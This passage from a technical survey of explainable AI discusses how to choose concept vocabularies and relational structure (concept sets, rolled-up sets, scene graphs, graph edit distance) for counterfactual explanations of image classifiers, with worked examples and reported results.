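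Dropping rare labels, a common practice, makes this worse. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, began with the 1,197 concepts in Broden and dropped any that occurred in fewer than 20 of their training images, which left 309. This is sensible for concepts that really are rare, but it would delete all 15 taxi labels, removing taxis from the vocabulary even though they appear in 45% of the photographs. The builder should therefore merge labels under a common parent before counting how often each merged label occurs.

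### "On", "riding" and "sitting on"

Predicates have the same problem, but they can't always be ordered from coarse to fine. "Taxi" is finer than "car" because every taxi is a car. For a person and a bike, "riding" and "sitting on" are both finer than "on", but neither implies the other, since a cyclist can ride standing on the pedals or sit on a parked bike.

Suppose a classifier labels 50 photographs "driver" and 50 "pedestrian" based only on whether the person is riding a bike. Of the drivers, 40 ride seated and 10 ride standing on the pedals. Of the pedestrians, 20 sit on a parked bike and 30 stand beside one. Annotators write one predicate per photograph. For the drivers, they write "riding" 25 times, "on" 15 times and "sitting on" 10 times. For the people sitting on parked bikes, they write "on" 12 times and "sitting on" 8 times.

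The table shows how well each predicate reproduces the outputs, first with the annotators' labels and then with a yes or no answer for every predicate in every photograph.

| Predicate | Annotators' single label | Yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|
| On | 53% | 80% |
| Riding | 75% | 100% |
| Sitting on | 52% | 70% |

A builder who sees that the annotators used three phrases for similar scenes might merge them all into "on". This removes the only distinction the classifier makes, yet it looks like an improvement because the merged predicate reproduces 80% of the outputs, compared with 75% for "riding" as written.

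A better solution is to record "on" as the parent of "riding" and "sitting on", and to let a pair of objects have several predicates. In the notation of the explanation dataset, this means adding riding ⊑ on and sittingOn ⊑ on to the general statements. A photograph labelled "riding" then also counts as "on". If a photograph is labelled only "on", whether it shows riding is left undecided, and the builder can ask people about just those photographs. This is more urgent with generated graphs, because generators tend to output "on" even where "riding" is true.

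Predicates can also be too fine. Splitting "riding" into "pedalling", "coasting" and "braking" would spread 50 photographs over three labels, and a still photograph often doesn't show which one applies.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

A word can be at the right level and still describe something the model has not learned to recognise. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this in their earlier work on overlooked factors. They point out that explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the model first learned to recognise beds and then used them to recognise bedrooms. If beds are harder to learn than bedrooms, that assumption can't be right.

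They fitted a linear classifier to predict each concept from the image features of a network trained on ImageNet, and measured the results by average precision. The classifier ranks all images by its score for a concept, and average precision is high if the images that contain the concept come first. They normalised the results as if every concept and class were equally common, at one image in 365 for the scenes, because it is easier to score well on common concepts.

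Precision looks low when a concept is rare. Suppose a bed classifier finds 80% of the beds and wrongly flags 1% of the images without one. If half the images contain a bed, 99% of its flags are right. If one in 365 does, only 18% are right, though a random ranking would score about 0.3%.

| Comparison | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts and Places scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
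| CUB attributes and bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether explanations happen to pick concepts that are easy to learn. They took ten random scenes and the five most important concepts for each, according to a method that splits the class score into contributions from concepts. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%. For "water park", which scored 38.3%, the concepts "roller coaster" (73.0%) and "hot tub" (59.1%) scored higher than the scene.

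They conclude that concepts must be learnable for an explanation to be correct, though this is not sufficient, and that explanations should use only concepts easier to learn than the classes.

### Whether a weak probe rules a concept out

The comparison favours the scene classes over the concepts. The class scores come from a network whose layers were all trained to recognise scenes, while each concept had only a linear classifier on fixed features, sometimes trained with little more than ten positive examples. A concept such as screen door may therefore score low because it had too few examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues repeated the test with features from a network trained on scenes and found no significant difference, so the choice of features probably doesn't explain the low scores.

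The inference also assumes that a model must recognise a concept well to use it. If a network detects only large beds seen from the front, and these are 30% of all beds, a probe for "bed" would do badly because it would miss the other 70%. But erasing a bed that the network does detect could still change the output from "bedroom" to something else, and "because of the bed" would then be the right explanation for that photograph.

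Experiments suggest that a property can determine a network's output while explaining little of the variation in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks reported both correctly every time on new lists. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy property explains over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer and the hard one around 5%.

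The gap exists partly because the networks learn the easy property first. Training them on the hard one first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap also exists partly because there are many ways to compute a hard property, which spread its traces over more dimensions.

These experiments measured how strongly the network represents a property, not whether a probe fails. A linear probe on the last hidden layer could read both properties, since the network's output is a linear function of that layer. A logistic regression on the original list would learn nothing about the hard property, because none of the four entries alone is related to whether their sum is odd. Yet one of the network's two outputs depends only on that property, so a failed probe shows only that the probed layer doesn't represent the concept linearly.

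A linear probe could read the easy property with at least 98% accuracy from an untrained network, so a successful probe doesn't show that a network has learned to use a concept.

The bias also affects methods that name single units. Even the units that carried the hard property tended to respond more to the easy one. Network Dissection names each unit after its best match, so it would probably name many of these units after the easy concept and miss the hard one.

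Results from a full-sized image classifier are kinder to the advice of Ramaswamy and colleagues. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from the last hidden layer of a network trained on ImageNet. They defined the complexity of a feature z in terms of how early a linear probe can read it:

K(z) = 1 − (1/n) Σ I(layer ℓ → z)

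The sum runs over the n layers, and I is the information about z that the probe extracts from layer ℓ. In a four-layer network, a feature with information values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 has a complexity of 0.1, while one with values of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9 has a complexity of 0.75. The simple features included detectors for grass, sky and lines, and the complex ones included detectors for ears and structured objects. Complex features tended to matter less to the network's decisions.

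This is a tendency among features that Fel and colleagues extracted from the network, not among words that people chose. It justifies some initial doubt about a concept that is hard to learn, but not deleting the concept, which can do harm. If a probe finds skyscrapers easily and taxis poorly, a rule that keeps only learnable concepts removes "taxi" and brings back the 70% explanation. It is better to keep the concept and test it by changing it in the images. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly propose generating pictures with and without a concept and comparing the model's outputs.

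### Trading size and simplicity against fidelity

A long list of concepts can match a model closely but be useless to a reader, so Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend keeping explanations under 32 concepts. How closely a short list can match the model depends on how finely the concepts are divided. In the example, the single concept "taxi" reproduces 95% of the outputs. With the 15 makes and models, five labels reproduce 65%, ten reproduce 80%, and all 15 are needed to reach 95%. To check a limit, the builder can plot the percentage of outputs reproduced against the number of concepts, on photographs not used for fitting, and see where the curve flattens.

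UFO turns such choices into settings. It is a surrogate in two steps. The first step turns the model's internal features into concept values, and the second turns those values into a prediction of the model's output. The method minimises

λ₁ × (mismatch with the model's output) + λ₂ × (mismatch with people's labels)

while a penalty pushes the weights of all but K concepts to zero. The user chooses K and two further settings. The surrogate can match the model's scores for all classes or only its top class. The concepts can be yes-or-no labels from people, probabilities, or numbers without limits.

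Ramaswamy and colleagues fixed K at 16 or 32 and varied the other two settings, so their results concern the form of the concepts, not their number. They explained scene classifiers at different levels of detail. This table gives the average distance between the surrogate's scores and the model's (lower is better), for surrogates designed to match all the scores.

| Form of the concepts | Indoor or outdoor | 16 groups of scenes |
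|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels | 4.20 | 2.95 |
| Probabilities | 6.79 | 2.54 |
| Unlimited numbers | 0.93 | 1.26 |

They describe the results as a trade-off in which explanations that are easier to understand match the model less well. The unlimited numbers did match best, but for the indoor-outdoor model, the probabilities, which are supposed to be harder to understand and more faithful than plain labels, matched the model less well than the labels did.

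The advantage of the unlimited numbers may also be partly an illusion. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that these values can carry other information, perhaps even about unlabeled concepts. This is concept leakage again, now in a surrogate, and it improves the match without helping the reader understand more.

Changing the settings also changed which concepts were most important. With yes-or-no labels, the top three for "bedroom" were bed, building (which counted against it) and pillow when the surrogate matched all scores, but cap, buffet and saucepan when it matched only the top class. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the ten most important concepts for each scene between settings. The median overlap was one concept for the detailed scenes and the 16 groups, and two for indoor and outdoor.

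Some of this disagreement arises because correlated concepts were removed separately for each form to avoid near-duplicates, so the surrogates were fitted to different lists of concepts. That can't explain the bedroom example, where both explanations used the same form. A builder can at least fit the surrogate under several settings and distrust any concept that appears under only one of them.

### Taking core concepts from ConceptNet

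Instead of starting with every label and cutting, a builder can start from what people know about a scene. Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*, used ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday facts, to define the *core concepts* of each scene. For a bedroom, these include bed, nightstand and lamp. They tried two versions:

- The broad set contains every concept that ConceptNet relates to the scene and that people labelled in pictures of it.
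- The narrow set keeps those that appear in a large share of the scene's pictures and adds the most frequent concepts even if ConceptNet doesn't link them to the scene. The required share is as high as possible while every scene still has a different set.

They then compared these sets with the concepts that a network's units matched in each picture. If a bedroom has seven core concepts and the units match four of them, the consistency is 4/7 ≈ 57%. When the network got a picture wrong, they expected the matched concepts to fit the predicted scene better than the true one. This held for 78.5% of the mistakes with the broad sets, 51.4% with the narrow ones, and 43.0% with each scene's ten most frequent concepts.

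The narrow sets were better for correct predictions. The units matched 53.7% of the core concepts in pictures the network classified correctly and 47.3% in pictures of the same scenes it misclassified. A broad list is therefore better for helping to show what caused an error, and a narrow list for helping to show what is typical of a scene.

These scores measure overlap with a list, and a network could match "lamp" without using that concept. In a separate test, Guan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they switched off the units that mostly matched core concepts, and rose slightly when they switched off units that mostly matched other concepts. This is better evidence that the lists capture something the network relies on, though the test covered groups of units, not individual words.

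Because ConceptNet describes what bedrooms normally contain, it is also unlikely to suggest an accidental clue, such as a photographer's watermark that appears on most of the bedroom pictures. A builder looking for mistakes needs to add words from other sources.

Guan and colleagues also used ConceptNet to merge concepts with similar meanings. They represented each concept by its position in the graph, grouped nearby concepts, and kept one name per group. Units matched their names best with 168 to 180 groups, up to 26.3% better than with the unmerged labels. They explain that using fewer groups merges unrelated concepts, while using more leaves synonyms in separate groups.

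Their leading example of a merger is "armchair" and "chair", which they say have the same meaning. But an armchair is a kind of chair, just as a taxi is a kind of car. A unit that responds to all chairs will get a better score after the merger, even if the network's output depends on the difference. A safer rule is to merge two names only if the surrogate reproduces the outputs equally well afterwards. Merging the 15 makes of taxi meets this condition, but merging "taxi" into "car" lowers the surrogate's fidelity by 45 percentage points.

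### Splitting concepts until they make sense

*CRAFT* (2023) describes a way to obtain the concepts from the network, without any list of words. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the images that the model assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, and cut them into crops.
2. Record the network's activations for each crop in a table A, and find two smaller tables such that A ≈ U × W. Each row of W is a concept, and U says how much of each concept a crop contains. All entries are zero or positive, so each crop is a sum of concepts.
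3. If a concept looks like a mixture, take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it.
4. Repeat the second step on these crops at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

In the street example, a first pass might find a concept whose crops show all kinds of vehicles, and a second pass might split it into taxis, buses and vans. The split is based on differences between the network's activations, so it doesn't depend on an annotator knowing the words.

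The researchers tested whether splitting concepts into sub-concepts helps people by showing them five crops and asking which one came from a different concept. People with machine-learning expertise were right 70.2% of the time for the original concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, which wasn't a significant difference. Other participants scored 61.1% and 67.0%, which was. Guessing would give 20%, so the original concepts were already fairly coherent. When asked whether a crop fitted better with the original concept or the sub-concept, both experts and non-experts chose the sub-concept about three times in four.

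CRAFT shows each coherent group as a set of image crops, which a person then has to name. For a group of yellow cabs, one person may write "taxi", another "car" and a third "yellow", and readers would predict different outputs for a white taxi depending on the name. CRAFT also has no fixed rule for when to stop splitting concepts into sub-concepts. It ranks concepts by how much the output varies when their amounts change at random. A builder could stop splitting a concept when its sub-concepts all affect the output in the same way.

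CRAFT is less suited to relations. It averages a convolutional network's activations over each crop, which discards where things are, and it doesn't distinguish a subject from an object. A group of crops may show people riding bikes, but "riding" then names the whole crop rather than an edge between two objects.

### Proposing concepts for each image

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, drop the fixed list altogether. A vision-language model looks at each image and proposes concepts in ordinary words. A second model marks the region that each concept occupies, and a third erases the region and fills in a plausible background. The score of a concept k in an image x is the fall in the classifier's confidence in its original answer:

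s(x, k) = f(x) − f(x without k)

Computing a concept's score requires only the classifier's outputs. If removing the taxi lowers confidence in A from 0.9 to 0.3, the score of "taxi" is 0.6.

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM, which uses an open vocabulary, with CE-FAM, which uses a fixed vocabulary and the classifier's internal activations. OCCAM found usable regions in 99.6% of images and CE-FAM in 82.0%. For ResNet50, a standard classifier, removing OCCAM's concepts lowered confidence by 47.2% on average, compared with 44.2% for CE-FAM's. Removing the concept with the largest effect in each image lowered it by 93.9% for OCCAM and 84.1% for CE-FAM. The open vocabulary therefore improves coverage and moderately increases the effect of removing concepts.

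Removal has its own bias towards coarse words. In a sample report on macaws, "parrot", "avian" and "macaw" had very large effects, while "beak" and "eye" had very small ones. The report suggested that the classifier doesn't mainly rely on the beak or the eye. But erasing the parrot removes the whole bird, including those parts, while erasing only the beak leaves the rest for the classifier to recognise. Russo and colleagues adjusted for region size in one later experiment. Erasing a random region of the same size would be another useful comparison.

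OCCAM stores the results of the separate removals in an *ontology*, a formal graph that links classes, images, concepts and the evidence for each. A language model can query this graph, for example for the concepts with the largest average effect on a class, and write a report. Thirty human raters scored these reports 4.70 out of 5 for how well they fitted a set of images. Reports written from the same evidence scored 4.55 when it was supplied as plain text and 4.33 when it was supplied as a simple structured file. The test covered only five classes, and Russo and colleagues treat the human ratings as a check on ratings by language models, not as a user study.

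The ontology starts without any relations between concepts, so the macaw report lists "parrot", "avian" and "tropical bird" separately. With an open vocabulary, merging such names therefore has to wait until after the experiments. The subclass links that an ontology allows could help with this, and a hierarchy of such links can also be used to set the penalty for replacing one concept with another in a counterfactual search.

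Removal experiments can't distinguish between names for the same region of an image. In a photograph of a taxi, "taxi", "car" and "vehicle" all refer to the same pixels, so erasing any of them gives the same image and the same score. OCCAM listed "youth" as a core concept for one model on a class of volleyball pictures, but erasing a youth from these pictures also erases a player.

Removing an object from an image can't show whether to call it a "taxi" or a "car", but replacing it can. The builder can swap the taxi for an ordinary car of the same size and colour in the same place. If the model's output changes, "car" is too coarse. To choose between "riding" and "sitting on", the builder can keep the man on the bike and change only the signs that it is moving.

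## Deciding how much relational structure to keep

A builder who has labels and a vocabulary can choose how much of each scene graph to use. A full graph can express differences that a list of objects can't. But comparing two graphs takes a program far longer than comparing two lists, and every relation adds another label that may be wrong.

### Three descriptions of one photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a man in a helmet riding a bike on a street. Its *concept set*, {man, bike, helmet, street}, lists the objects but not the relations between them.

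Dervakos and colleagues also use a richer description, in which each object carries its outgoing relations. They get it by *rolling up* the relations into the objects' labels. If an object has the relation r to something called C, they add the compound concept ∃r.C, meaning "has the relation r to some C". The photograph then becomes a set with one label for each object:

{man, ∃riding.bike, ∃wearing.helmet}, {bike, ∃on.street}, {helmet}, {street}

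The full graph has four nodes and three edges. It records which bike the man is riding, whereas the rolled-up set records only that he is riding a bike. The table shows what each description can distinguish.

| What differs between two photographs | Concept set | Rolled-up set | Full graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| One man is on a bike, or ten men are on ten bikes | Same | Same | Different |
| The rider wears the helmet, or it hangs from the handlebars | Same | Different | Different |
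| The rider wears the helmet, or a bystander does | Same | Different | Different |
| Of two motorbikes, the person rides the one in the shop or the one on the road | Same | Same | Different |

The motorbike example comes from Dimitriou and colleagues, who point out that a person on a motorbike in a shop may be trying it out before buying it. The rolled-up labels are the same whichever motorbike the person is on: {person, ∃riding.motorbike}, {motorbike, ∃in.store} and {motorbike, ∃on.road}, plus one each for the shop and the road.

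They also argue for graphs over sets using the example of a helmet that the rider isn't wearing. This is a good argument against plain concept sets, but rolled-up sets handle it, because only a man who is wearing a helmet has ∃wearing.helmet in his label. Counting doesn't require a graph either. A builder can keep ten copies of a label instead of one and compare the lists the same way as sets.

People who build the concepts into the model have to choose between an ordinary bottleneck and a relational one before training.

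### Retrieving the nearest image

With any of the three descriptions, the search for a counterfactual explanation has the same steps:

1. Describe every image in the explanation dataset.
2. Run the classifier on every image and record the output.
3. Compute the edit distance between every pair of descriptions.
4. For the image to be explained, choose a target class. Among the images with that output, find the one at the smallest distance.
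5. Show this image together with the edits that lead to it.

Step 3 takes the most time, because 500 images form 124,750 pairs. But the distances don't depend on the classifier, so a builder can reuse them to explain another classifier on the same images. Once the distances are available, each explanation needs only one pass through the list.

The choice of target class depends on what the user wants to know. To explain a mistake, the natural target is the correct class. When the images have true labels, Dimitriou and colleagues use the class most often confused with the original one. Without true labels, they use the class of the nearest image with a different output.

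An earlier version of the method also used the classifier's confidence. Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, searched for a path from the original image to the target class that could pass through other images on the way. The cost of each step was

distance between the descriptions / change in the classifier's output

so the search favoured small changes in content that produced large changes in output.

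This formula can lead to strange detours. Suppose the classifier gives one photograph a score of 0.4 for "driver" and another a score of 0.6, and their descriptions are 4 apart. The direct step has a weight of 4 / 0.2 = 20. A third photograph is at a distance of 2 from each but has a score of 0. Going through it gives a total weight of 2 / 0.4 + 2 / 0.6 ≈ 8.3, so the path with the lowest total weight first goes to a photograph with an even lower score for "driver". Retrieval by distance alone, which Dervakos and colleagues adopted later, doesn't have this problem.

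### What an edit costs

If every edit cost the same, replacing a man with a woman would count as much as replacing him with a helmet. Dervakos and colleagues therefore take the costs from a taxonomy. In their example, cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, and mammals and insects are animals. The cost of replacing one concept with another is the number of links on the shortest path between them:

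- cat → mammal → dog costs 2.
- cat → mammal → animal → insect → ant costs 4.

The universal concept, ⊤, is above "animal" and covers everything. The cost of inserting or deleting a concept is the length of the path between it and ⊤, which is 1 for "animal" and 3 for "cat" or "ant". Specific concepts therefore have a higher cost than general ones. Relations have their own hierarchy, and their costs are calculated in the same way. A user can also set costs by hand, for example by making the cost of changing "old" to "young" infinite because nobody can make that change.

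These costs depend on how finely someone has divided each branch of the taxonomy. Suppose an editor inserts "feline" between "cat" and "mammal", and "canine" between "dog" and "mammal". The animals are no less alike than before, but some of the costs go up.

| Edit | Original taxonomy | With "feline" and "canine" |
|---|---|---|
| Replace cat with dog | 2 | 4 |
| Replace cat with ant | 4 | 5 |
| Insert ant | 3 | 3 |

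This can change which image the search retrieves. Suppose the image to be explained shows a cat, and the target class has two images, one of a dog and one of a cat and an ant. With the original taxonomy, the dog image is nearer, at a distance of 2 against 3, so the explanation is to replace the cat with a dog. With the new words, the photographs and the classifier are the same, but the image with the ant is nearer, at 3 against 4, so the explanation is to add an ant.

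WordNet, which supplies the costs in most of this work, does contain both "feline" and "canine". Dervakos and colleagues acknowledge that path length isn't necessarily the best measure of similarity. Filandrianos and colleagues let a builder weight links differently, and giving each of the four links around the new words a weight of one half would restore the original costs, but somebody has to notice the problem first. A builder can recompute an explanation with a few reasonable sets of weights and distrust it if the retrieved image keeps changing.

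### Matching one set to another

To find the distance between two concept sets, a program has to match the concepts in one set to those they turn into in the other. It builds a *bipartite graph*, with one image's concepts on the left, the other's on the right, and a weighted link between each left-hand and right-hand concept. It then looks for the pairing with the lowest total weight. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) adds dummy nodes to the graph, so that pairing a concept with a dummy means deleting or inserting it.

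Ten concepts can be paired with ten others in 3,628,800 ways. Standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm find the pairing with the best total score without trying them all, because the score of each pair is fixed in advance.

More than one set of edits may give the shortest distance. Filandrianos and colleagues work out the distance from {cat, insect} to {animal}. Turning the cat into an animal adds 2 to the distance, and so does deleting the insect. Alternatively, deleting the cat adds 3 and turning the insect into an animal adds 1. Both sets total 4, so the explanation the reader sees depends on which one the program happens to return. Importance scores computed over many images include these arbitrary choices.

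Comparing rolled-up sets requires matching at two levels. The program first computes the distance between each object's label in one image and each label in the other, which takes 25 small matchings for two images with five objects each. It then does a single matching of objects to objects that minimizes the total of these distances. This takes more computation than comparing plain sets, but is still fast.

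### Why exact graph edit distance is hard to compute

In a graph, how much editing it takes to pair two objects depends on how the program pairs the others. Suppose two photographs each show two men riding two bikes. Pairing a man in one photograph with a man in the other takes no editing. But if the program pairs that man's bike with a bike that the man he was paired with isn't riding, the *riding* edges no longer line up, and the program has to delete and insert edges. Because it can't work out the editing for each pair in advance, the method for sets no longer works.

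Computing exact graph edit distance is *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. One way to prove that it is NP-hard is to show that a fast method for it would also give a fast way to solve another NP-hard problem, deciding whether a road map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

Suppose the map has 20 towns and 35 roads, and we compare it with a ring of 20 towns and 20 roads, ignoring the towns' names and counting every edit as 1. The map has 15 more roads than the ring, so at least 15 edits are needed. Fifteen are enough only if deleting roads leaves a ring, which means the map contains the round trip. Anyone who could compute the edit distance quickly could therefore tell whether the trip exists.

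Scene graphs are usually easier to match than this because their names rule out most pairings, such as a man with a street. Names help less in a crowd of identical people, or on a bird with the same colour on many parts.

Dimitriou and colleagues used a faster algorithm that doesn't always find the exact edit distance. Even so, computing the distances between all 422 of their bird graphs took 46,220 seconds (almost 13 hours), or about half a second per pair. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so 10,000 images would take about ten months at the same speed.

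### Approximating the distance with a graph neural network

To reduce this work, Dimitriou and colleagues train a *graph neural network*, a network that takes a graph as input. It turns each scene graph into a single list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar graphs have similar embeddings. The method works as follows:

1. Compute edit distances for about half of the pairs in the collection.
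2. Represent each object by a list of numbers that reflects how people use its name.
3. Add to each object's numbers those of the objects connected to it, then average over all objects to get the embedding of the graph.
4. Train the network so that the squared distance between two embeddings is close to the edit distance between the two graphs.
5. To explain an image, retrieve the image in the target class with the most similar embedding, and compute the edits for this pair only.

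For a graph with n objects, step 3 gives the embedding

h = (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼ)

where uᵢ represents object i and the inner sum runs over its neighbours j.

Once the network is trained, retrieval takes about 0.03 seconds. The whole procedure saves less time, because training requires computing so many edit distances. Dimitriou and colleagues report a training time of 32,691 seconds for the birds, which is 29% less than computing all the distances would take. For two collections from Visual Genome, the saving was about 14%. The network is also trained on the collection it later searches, so new images may require further training.

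The formula has a more serious limitation. Dimitriou and colleagues used a single layer, in which case uᵢ depends only on the object's name. Each uᵢ then appears in the sum once for the object itself and once for each of its neighbours, so the formula simplifies to

h = (1/n) Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ) uᵢ

where dᵢ is the number of objects connected to object i. The embedding depends on the names of the objects and on how many connections each has, but not on the predicates. Changing *riding* to *standing beside* leaves it the same. Because h is an average, one man on a bike also has the same embedding as ten men on ten bikes, if the graphs contain nothing else. The person on the motorbike in the shop has the same embedding as the person on the motorbike on the road, too, since the two motorbikes have the same name and merely swap their numbers of connections.

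If the network works as this formula describes, retrieval loses some of the distinctions that justified using a graph. A nonlinear step between the adding and the averaging, which such networks often have, could separate the two motorbikes, but it would not recover the predicates or the ten riders. The weakness is in the choice of image; the edits in step 5 still come from the complete graphs, so an explanation can still mention *riding*.

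A builder could address both problems by making each predicate its own node between the subject and the object, and by summing the objects' numbers instead of averaging them.

### Results on birds and everyday scenes

Dimitriou and colleagues compared their graph method with concept sets on CUB and on two collections of 500 graphs from Visual Genome. One was a random sample. The other contained denser graphs, with an average of 7.3 objects and 9.0 relations. Only about one object in fifteen in these graphs had no relations. On CUB, they also tested a region-swapping method by Simon Vandenhende and colleagues, which has access to the classifier's internal features and looks for parts of one photograph to exchange with parts of another.

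The table gives the average number of edits, the average graph edit distance between the original image and the retrieved one, and how often each method retrieved the image with the smallest such distance. For Visual Genome, the distances cover only cases where the two methods chose different images.

| Collection | Method | Edits | Distance | Nearest image found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Region swapping | 13.13 | 257.20 | 2% |
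| CUB | Concept sets | 11.73 | 263.80 | 2% |
| CUB | Graphs | 10.50 | 211.69 | 19% |
| Visual Genome, dense | Concept sets | 12.20 | 128.67 | 25% |
| Visual Genome, dense | Graphs | 12.11 | 122.41 | 25% |
| Visual Genome, random | Concept sets | 19.67 | 186.77 | 20% |
| Visual Genome, random | Graphs | 19.72 | 180.67 | 21% |

On CUB, the graph method needed about one fewer edit than concept sets and nearly three fewer than region swapping. Its average distance was 20% lower than that of concept sets. For a photograph of one complete bird, concept sets sometimes mistakenly retrieved a photograph that showed several birds or only part of a bird.

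This is good evidence that a plain list of a bird's parts and colours is not enough, because it can't distinguish a white throat and black belly from a black throat and white belly. It isn't evidence that a builder needs a full graph. The CUB graphs only connect the bird to its parts and the parts to their attributes. If each part appears once, a rolled-up set with labels such as {throat, ∃colour.white} contains everything in the graph. Dimitriou and colleagues used sets without relations on both CUB and Visual Genome, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain rolling up would have achieved.

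A short list of edits can lead to an unrealistic image. The region-swapping method suggested that a Gray Catbird needed only a striped wing to be classified as a Mockingbird. Dimitriou and colleagues checked the attributes of the resulting bird and found combinations, such as a ring around the eye and a grey breast, that no Mockingbird in the dataset has. Their method avoids this by listing the full set of edits that leads to a real photograph. However, some of these edits may not matter to the classifier because, as Spanos and colleagues note, part of the list may be enough to change the output.

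On Visual Genome, the gain from using graphs almost disappears. The two methods retrieved the same image in 75% of cases for the dense collection and 73% for the random one. When they retrieved different images, the graph method's were 5% closer in the dense collection and 3% closer in the random one. In the random collection, the graph method needed slightly more edits, although they were smaller.

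The disagreements include some convincing cases. For a photograph of a surfer riding a board, the graph method retrieved another man on a board, while the sets retrieved a man holding one. For a food photograph, the graph method used the relation between the toppings and what was under them to find a pizza. The sets found something with similar ingredients, such as bread and sausage.

Many objects in the random collection had no relation to anything, and Dimitriou and colleagues acknowledge that similar objects can matter more than similar structure when a graph has few relations. The gain may also have been small because the embedding formula leaves out predicates. The results don't separate the two explanations, because nobody tested a network that used the predicates.

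The kind of network also matters. GIN, which is more powerful in theory, found the nearest image for only 3% of the random collection, compared with 21% for the simpler network in the table. Dimitriou and colleagues think their small graphs depend mostly on each object's immediate neighbours, which suits the simpler network.

Even the better network usually misses the nearest image. On CUB, it ranked that image first for 19% of the birds and in the top four for 49%. A builder could therefore find the nearest image more often by retrieving several candidates and computing the edit distance for each, which would take about two seconds for four candidates.

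### The problem with graph edit distance as a yardstick

The last two columns of the table measure success by graph edit distance, which favours the graph method. Its network was trained to reproduce these distances, and its training data included the distances for about half of the pairs in each collection. Concept sets minimise a different distance, and the region-swapping method was not designed to minimise distances between descriptions. A higher score for the graph method therefore mainly shows that the training worked.

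Dimitriou and colleagues defend the distance measure by arguing that it depends only on meaning, covers both objects and relations, always gives the same result, applies to any kind of method, and is already accepted by researchers. These are good reasons to use it to measure how similar two descriptions are. But a smaller distance doesn't make an explanation more faithful, because the classifier only determines which images are in the target class. The distance also changes with the taxonomy, as the cat and the ant showed, and the reference values came from an algorithm that doesn't always find the smallest distance.

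The methods need to be compared on a test that none of them was built to pass. Researchers could photograph people standing beside bikes, then photograph each person riding the same bike in the same place, so that the two photographs differ in one known relation. They could then mix these pairs into a large collection and count how often each method, given one photograph, retrieves its partner. People's judgements are another independent check, and people who compared the retrieved bird images tended to prefer those retrieved by the graph method.

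### Several levels of detail in one method

*U-CECE* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, preprint, April 2026) treats the three descriptions as levels of a single method. Concept sets give broad explanations, rolled-up sets cover simple interactions, and graphs preserve the full structure. The builder chooses a level based on the available data and computing time.

The method has two modes for graphs. The more precise one uses a network trained on edit distances, like the one described above, and works within a fixed collection. The other uses a *graph autoencoder*, which compresses a graph into an embedding and learns to rebuild the graph from it. The autoencoder can be trained without edit distances and can embed graphs that were not in the collection. *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2024) had already compared supervised and unsupervised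 networks for this task.

Using an autoencoder still involves the difficulty of comparing graphs, because checking whether it has rebuilt a graph correctly requires matching the nodes in the copy to those in the original. Krzakala, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *The quest for the GRAph Level autoEncoder (GRALE)*, train a second network to do this matching. They argue that although matching two arbitrary graphs is NP-hard, a network might learn to match the graphs in a particular dataset. This is plausible for scene graphs, where the same objects and relations recur often.

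*U-CECE* was tested on CUB and Visual Genome. People and vision-language models judged the images retrieved with graphs to be equivalent in meaning to those chosen by exact graph edit distance, and often preferred them. This supports using the fast approximation, but it also gives reason to doubt that the smallest graph edit distance identifies the best explanation.

### Choosing a level for a particular task

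A builder can often tell from the collection that a description is too coarse. If two images have the same description but different outputs, the distance between them is zero, and the explanation is an empty list of edits. With concept sets, this happens whenever a "driver" and a "pedestrian" photograph both contain a man, a bike and a street. The builder can start with concept sets, count the images that get an empty explanation, and look at some of them. If the missing difference is a relation, rolling up may be enough. If the difference depends on which of several similar objects takes part in the relation, the builder needs a graph. If the vocabulary has no name for the difference, more structure won't help.

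A builder who does need graphs can still use lists of objects to avoid most of the graph-distance computation. Turning one graph into another includes turning the first graph's objects into the second's, so the exact graph distance is never smaller than the distance between the two lists, as long as each change to an object adds the same amount to both distances and the lists keep duplicates. Suppose three candidates have list distances of 3, 5 and 9, and the program computes graph distances of 8 and 6 for the first two. The third candidate's graph distance must be at least 9, so the program can skip it and return the second as the nearest. This works for new images too, without training a network.

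Full graphs matter less when summarizing many explanations. Dimitriou and colleagues summarize explanations by splitting the edits into triples and counting them. For example, the most common edits for turning a Parakeet Auklet into a Least Auklet include removing (beak, shape, specialized) and adding (beak, shape, cone). The counts don't record which triples belonged to the same bird. The graph affects the summary only through which images are paired and how their objects are matched.

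Errors in generated labels are a reason to keep fewer relations. Suppose a generator gets each predicate right with a probability of 0.7, and two photographs have the same nine relations. For each relation, the probability that at least one of the two graphs has it wrong is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The graphs could then differ in four or five relations because of mistakes alone, which is enough to hide the one real difference between standing beside a bike and riding it. Concept sets avoid these errors but also lose the real difference. As a compromise, the builder can keep only the predicates that did well in an audit of the labels, such as *riding* and *wearing*, before computing any distances.

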